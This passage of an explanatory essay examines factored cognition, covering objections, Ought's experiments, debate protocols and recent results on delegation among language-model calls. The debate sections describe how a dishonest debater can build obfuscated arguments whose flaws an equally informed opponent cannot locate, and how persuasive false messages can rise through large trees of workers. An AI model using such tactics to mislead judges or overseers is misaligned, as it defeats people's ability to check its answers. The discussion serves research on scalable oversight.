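Defenders answer that companies are a poor guide to how copies of one agent would behave. Economists attribute much of the waste in organisations to conflicting interests, which copies would not have. Additional copies would also cost almost nothing, so a tree could devote 99% of its work to coordination and checking. Once developers had worked out a good protocol, every copy would follow it, while a company has to train each new employee. And 100 rounds of amplification with two helpers each would approximate a group of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could try strategies that no human organisation has the staff for.

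Shared interests would remove office politics, but small companies whose employees trust each other have coordination problems too. The laser specialist in the example doesn't suggest the software solution because they don't know it exists.

Having many inexpensive copies would help more with this. If the instrument has 50 components, a tree of copies could check, for each of the 1,225 pairs, whether changing one component would solve a problem with the other. This works as long as somebody has listed the right components, and the customer's real requirement may not be on the list. The argument from size seems weakest to me, because larger groups help only if small groups of copies already do better than one copy, and bureaucracies don't generally improve as they grow. The shared protocol is the easiest advantage to test with people, but Ought stopped before a practised team had tried one.

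### Persuasive errors in a large tree

In large trees, persuasive messages may spread upwards whether or not they are true. A worker near the bottom might ignore the assigned question and instead make a stirring argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the worker above is convinced, they pass the message on. If two such messages reach the same worker, the more persuasive one is more likely to continue upwards. This can happen even if every worker is trying to help.

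A tree with ten levels of delegation and six sub-questions per worker has about 60 million workers at the bottom. If one in a million writes a message like this, about 60 such messages start moving up, and the worker at the top may read the most persuasive of them.

Carefully chosen workers could watch for this danger, and experiments could expose a false claim however convincing it sounds. Stuhlmüller noted in the talk for Ought that keeping questions and answers short reduces one class of security vulnerabilities. But short messages also remove context, which led judges in Ought's film review study to accept a false claim about high-school activists. Many important questions don't allow a quick experiment, and a worker who checks messages for manipulation has to read them and so is exposed to it. Nobody has measured how strong the effect would be. Popular falsehoods also spread through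 human institutions, yet working in teams is usually worthwhile. But the risk grows with the size of the tree, and the theoretical case for splitting depends on allowing deep trees.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In a debate, an opponent is supposed to catch false arguments by pointing to the step that fails. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this often doesn't work. They ran debates between people on physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

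One example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors smaller than itself and supports this with a standard test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater denies it, choosing a number X and claiming that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing where the factors lie, which nobody could work out at the time. The honest debater can only say that there is an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

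Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would defeat debate, since the honest side could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To construct one, a debater starts with an answer and picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim, argues that it supports the answer, and defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false conclusion. The debater never has to know which assumptions are false, so an equally well-informed opponent may not know either.

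A judge cannot reject every long, fragile argument, because honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 steps. To side with the honest debater at the bottom of the argument, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they considered probably unreasonable. Spot checks help little. If an argument has a million steps and one error, checking 1,000 steps at random misses the error 99.9% of the time.

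Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate and iterated amplification could verify any conclusion supported by an argument made of understandable steps, however long the argument. They came to expect this to work only if the argument is small enough to be searched for errors with the computing power used in training, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident because of concepts formed through long experience, yet unable to write a case of reasonable length that a layperson could check. The textbook problem therefore also arises when checking an answer.

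The doubly-efficient protocols of 2023 avoid obfuscated arguments by giving up recursion, but a debater must then write out the complete argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps recursion and changes who has to find the error. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

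In the RSA-2048 example, Bob would not have to know which of Alice's two claims is false. If neither debater knows, he can give each claim a probability of 50%. Those estimates are too low to support her argument, and she cannot tell whether either one is too high or too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any given Alice, there is a Bob who wins on average when her argument is false and doesn't need much more computing power than she does.

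Under this protocol, an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. An argument with 100 independent steps that must all hold is unstable. If each step has a probability of 99.9%, the whole argument holds about 90% of the time, but if Bob puts each step at 99%, this falls to 37%. The same change would hardly matter to an argument that needs only 60 of its 100 steps. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined as authors corrected the error.

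If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as an error on the side of safety, which makes sense for a developer who is mainly worried about deception. But it means the protocol offers less support for the factored cognition hypothesis. If an important conclusion depends on a hundred delicate steps, the new protocol protects the judge from a false version of the argument but can't establish the true one.

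### Two readings of Relay

Because of these objections, sceptics regard Ought's Relay experiment, the programming game with ten-minute turns, as a failure that anyone with experience of companies could have predicted. They cite a participant's story in which the notes were mostly useless and players kept repeating each other's work, until one person ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. The story does not quite match the published results. In the story, turns last about five minutes, and in the published results, players on one of the solved puzzles quickly built on what earlier players had left them.

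Some researchers who are more hopeful about factored cognition had also expected poor results. They argue that Ought chose tests that would be informative if they succeeded but would not refute the idea if they failed. Ought's plans from the time partly support this argument. The 2018 talk for Ought lists problems that Stuhlmüller picked because they were likely to be difficult for the method, such as puzzles that people solve only after a night's sleep. According to Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018), Ought wanted to delay extensive experiments until its software could reuse earlier work automatically. Until then, it planned small trials to gather evidence, with little effort, of how much harder it is to split tasks when the workers are truly isolated.

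A predicted failure is weak evidence. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a sceptic gave Relay a 95% chance of failing and a supporter gave it 80%. An observer who began undecided between them should move only to about 54% in favour of the sceptic after a failure, whereas a success would have moved the observer to 80% in favour of the supporter.

This defence works better for the challenge problems than for the Relay puzzles and SAT questions that Ought used, which one person could solve in a single sitting. A fairer test would need far more workers than Ought could recruit, and they would need to have practised a common protocol.

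## What do language-model systems add to the evidence?

Ought never had enough practised workers for a fair test, but a developer can now start thousands of copies of a language model that all follow the same protocol. Each copy starts with an empty context, so isolation is easy. But each copy has everything the model learned in training, so a good result may come more from that knowledge than from splitting up the task. Many "multi-agent" systems also give every agent the full question, or have a lead agent that reads everything, which makes them weaker tests of whether agents with little context can solve complex tasks.

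### Early tests

EleutherAI, an open research group, tried factored cognition on GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. One task was to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 got 66% right when it wrote out the intermediate steps and 15% when it gave only an answer. With three levels, it got 17% and 2%. This shows that writing out the steps helped, but it provides little evidence about isolated workers because GPT-3 wrote all the steps in a single context.

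A second test did use separate calls. GPT-3 had to evaluate a function defined in terms of several values of another function, by listing the values it needed, computing each one, and combining them. This raised accuracy from 2.8% to 22% at the first level, but accuracy at the third level was only 0.9%. Each call was short-lived and contained little of the whole problem, though worked examples had taught GPT-3 how to split it. The method barely helped with mathematical word problems, where GPT-3 scored 22.5% and guessing would score 20%. EleutherAI suspected that the hard part was working out which calculation to do, which the worked examples didn't explain.

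Ought's 2022 primer taught programmers to write "recipes", programs that describe how to break down a task. A recipe makes the breakdown explicit, so people can inspect it, but a programmer usually has to come up with the breakdown first.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023), a paper from Anthropic, tested how answering sub-questions in separate contexts affects a model's reasoning. A version of Claude answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. It scored 86.0% with chain of thought, which means reasoning step by step in one context. It scored 85.6% when it wrote and answered sub-questions in one context, and 81.8% when it answered them in separate contexts without seeing the original question. Both of the last two methods split the question, so hiding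 the context seems to have lowered accuracy by nearly four percentage points.

In return, the model's stated reasoning more faithfully reflected how it reached its answers. When the researchers added misleading cues to the questions, accuracy fell by 11.3 points with chain of thought, by 16.0 when sub-questions were answered in one context, and by 3.6 when they were answered in separate contexts. The protection therefore came from separating the contexts, not from splitting the question. Someone who wants to supervise a model's reasoning might accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for more faithful reasoning. However, the model still read the full question when it wrote the sub-questions and when it combined the answers, so only the contexts used to answer sub-questions lacked the full question.

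In 2023, sceptics were still asking for one natural task on which giving sub-problems to separate processes works better than good prompting. The best example was Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code and does worse when its designers remove parts of its control program. This shows that the program around a model can affect performance, but not that workers do better with less context. A more optimistic researcher thought there was a 50% chance that hiding context from workers would eventually help about as much as chain of thought.

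### A million correct moves

Long chains of small steps tend to fail because errors compound, as they did in Ought's film-review trees. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that voting can prevent this. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER got every move right. In earlier tests, models working alone had begun to fail after five or six disks.

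MAKER chose each move by making new calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. MAKER kept making calls until one answer led every other by three votes. Three identical answers at the start were enough, but if one of the first three differed, the leading answer needed two more votes in a row.

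In a trial on sample moves, single calls were wrong 0.22% of the time, which would make a perfect run of a million moves practically impossible with one call per move. If errors are independent and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance that a wrong move wins by three votes is about (0.0022/0.9978)³, or one in 93 million. The whole run then has a 98.9% chance of being perfect, compared with only 0.6% if the required lead is two votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks would need few extra votes per step.

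The errors were not fully independent. MAKER discarded very long or badly formatted answers because they often came from calls whose reasoning had gone wrong, and those calls tended to fail on the same moves. One move still required 18 votes. Voting fails if most calls give the same wrong answer.

MAKER's workers were about as short-lived as workers can be, but they needed little context because the current position contains everything a player needs to choose the next move. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied both the step size and the strategy. They set out to test execution, and they leave open how a system could discover good decompositions. MAKER is therefore strong evidence that a very long chain of tiny steps can be reliable given the right procedure, but it doesn't show that workers can find that procedure.

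A smaller experiment in the same paper let the model do the splitting. In some calls it proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems, and in others it voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is a better test of the hypothesis, but multiplication is the easiest kind of task to split, as in the example of 37 × 24.

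### Letting the model cut up its own input

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gave the model much more control. The system stores a long input outside the model's context, as a variable in a programming environment. The top-level model starts with little more than the question, the length of the text and its opening. It then writes code to search the text, cut it into slices and send them to other model calls, whose answers it can store without reading them all. The variable works much like the pointers in Stuhlmüller's scheme. At recursion depth 1, the sub-calls go to an ordinary model, while at greater depths the called models can also write code and make further calls.

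The table gives scores out of 100, with GPT-5 as the top-level model and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls. CodeQA contains questions about collections of program files, and BrowseComp-Plus requires facts from several documents in a set of 1,000. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries. OpenCode is a coding agent that kept the text in a file in these tests.

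| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Text outside the context, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursion depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursion depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| OpenCode | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, most of the gain came from moving the text out of the model's context. Delegation added little, and OpenCode did at least as well as recursion at depth 1. Sub-calls mattered more on OOLONG, where they raised the score from 36 to 56. Classifying an OOLONG entry requires understanding it, and code alone can only look for keywords. On OOLONG-Pairs, the system without sub-calls achieved more than half of the improvement seen at depth 3. The remaining 32 points are some of the best evidence for recursion, especially because the inputs,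 at about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), fitted easily into GPT-5's context.

The sub-calls at depth 1 match the hypothesis's description of short-lived agents with limited context, since each receives only a question and whatever text the code passes to it. The top-level model doesn't, because it has the overall question and runs until the end. Labelling list entries is also unusually easy to divide, because the label of one entry doesn't depend on the others.

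A further test shows how much performance depends on how a problem is split. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% with recursion, mostly because of large gains in logic and chess. In mathematics, recursion lowered its score from 26.0% to 5.6%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to split the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. The model could evidently use a good split in mathematics that it had not found itself.

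Greater depth also helped some models and harmed others. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, the OOLONG score was 48 at depth 1 and 32 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues blame the drop on programming errors, which became more damaging when the sub-calls had to write code too. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tried the method on two other open models, and both scored lower on OOLONG at depth 2 than at depth 1. DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 42.1% to 33.7%, and Kimi K2 from 60% to 55%. Kimi K2 did best with no recursion, scoring 86.6%.

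Wang ran each test once on only 20 questions, so a five-point difference is a single question. Some of the losses came from answers in the wrong format. But one failure illustrates the danger of losing context. When asked to find "magic numbers" hidden in a text, DeepSeek at depth 2 instead listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which nuclear physicists call magic numbers.

Hiding context can also keep a model from learning a method that fails on longer problems. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to evaluate expressions made of nested functions. One model was given the full record of the calculation, and the other only its current sub-problem. Both were nearly perfect on calculations as long as those in training. When the records were 25% to 50% longer than the training limit, the model with the full record got 24.5%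 right, and the model with only the sub-problem got 99.3% right.

In one follow-up test, an intermediate value always matched the final answer during training. The model with the full record learned to copy that value and got only 7% right when the two no longer matched. The isolated model, which never saw the value while working on the final answer, got 87.3% right in the same cases. This supports short contexts, but only to a limited extent, because the training examples already contained a correct split and each sub-problem included everything needed to solve it. Outside such artificial tasks, it can be hard to know in advance which parts of the context are irrelevant.

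### One agent or several on the same budget

Teams of agents often use far more computation than a single agent, which makes their successes hard to interpret. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave teams and single agents the same limit on reasoning tokens and tested them on questions that required several linked facts. In the team design closest to factored cognition, a planner split the question into roughly independent parts, parallel workers answered them, and another call combined the results. With 1,000 tokens, this team averaged 36.9% across the models and question sets, compared with 41.8% for the single agent. With 10,000 tokens, the averages were 39.9% and 42.6%. The team did better only at 100 tokens, which was too few for either to reason usefully.

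Tran and Kiela explain the result with information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that agents write from that context. Since *M* depends only on *C*, the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does (I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)). An ideal reader of the full context therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages.

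The inequality assumes an ideal reader, but real models can get lost in a long text. Tran and Kiela tested the effect of this by corrupting the context. When they replaced 70% of its tokens with random ones, a team of agents working through the question in sequence clearly beat the single agent. Adding irrelevant sentences, which is closer to what happens in practice, narrowed the single agent's lead but did not remove it.

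The kind of task matters even more in a larger comparison. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with matched computing budgets. The table shows the relative difference between the teams' average scores and those of a single agent.

| Task | Change with a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
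| Searching websites | −35% to +9% |
| Routine office work | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, agents can search different sources at the same time, and a team with a lead agent raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%. In Minecraft, each action changes which action should come next. One agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team assigned recipe lookup and inventory checks to separate agents, and used up its budget on messages about steps that didn't need delegating.

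Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of a task. If that holds for newer models, teams will add less on the same tasks as models get stronger. But the statistical model behind the 45% figure explained only 37% of the variation in performance, and with six sets of tasks it is hard to separate the effect of a model's ability from the effect of the kind of work.

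These teams only loosely match factored cognition. Their agents could use tools over many turns, and some designs let them talk to one another or gave them all the same problem. The equal budgets are also stricter than the hypothesis requires, since it allows very large trees. But equal budgets matter for judging whether factored cognition can compete with other methods, because a developer can spend the same money letting one agent think for longer.

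### Leading agents in late 2026

The best commercial agents combine delegation with long contexts and saved notes. *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens. Earlier models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handled a full window by compaction, which OpenAI describes as summarising the work so far. InfoQ (2026) reports that Astra can also keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows. Astra can therefore look up details that were left out of the notes, which a player in Ought's Relay experiment could not do.

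Anthropic's agents work in a similar way. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5 accepts up to a million tokens of input and can run sub-agents in parallel. Anthropic reports that the model stays focused over millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes. Its successor can work on a loosely defined problem for days while directing sub-agents, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. The lead agent is very different from Stuhlmüller's 15-minute worker because it keeps the plan and can detect when the project has been divided in the wrong place. The sub-agents may begin with little context, but an agent with an overview of the whole project directs them.

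Trained models can also do some of the work that developers used to build into the surrounding program. Earlier Claude models needed a complex set of aids to play Pokémon, but Fable 5 finished the game using only images of the screen. Training can improve delegation too. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 recorded examples of recursive problem-solving, and its scores on four unrelated tasks rose by a median of 28%. The model mainly had to learn the top-level job of handling the text and deciding what to delegate. They did little training on the sub-calls, because answering one takes roughly the same skills as ordinary reasoning.
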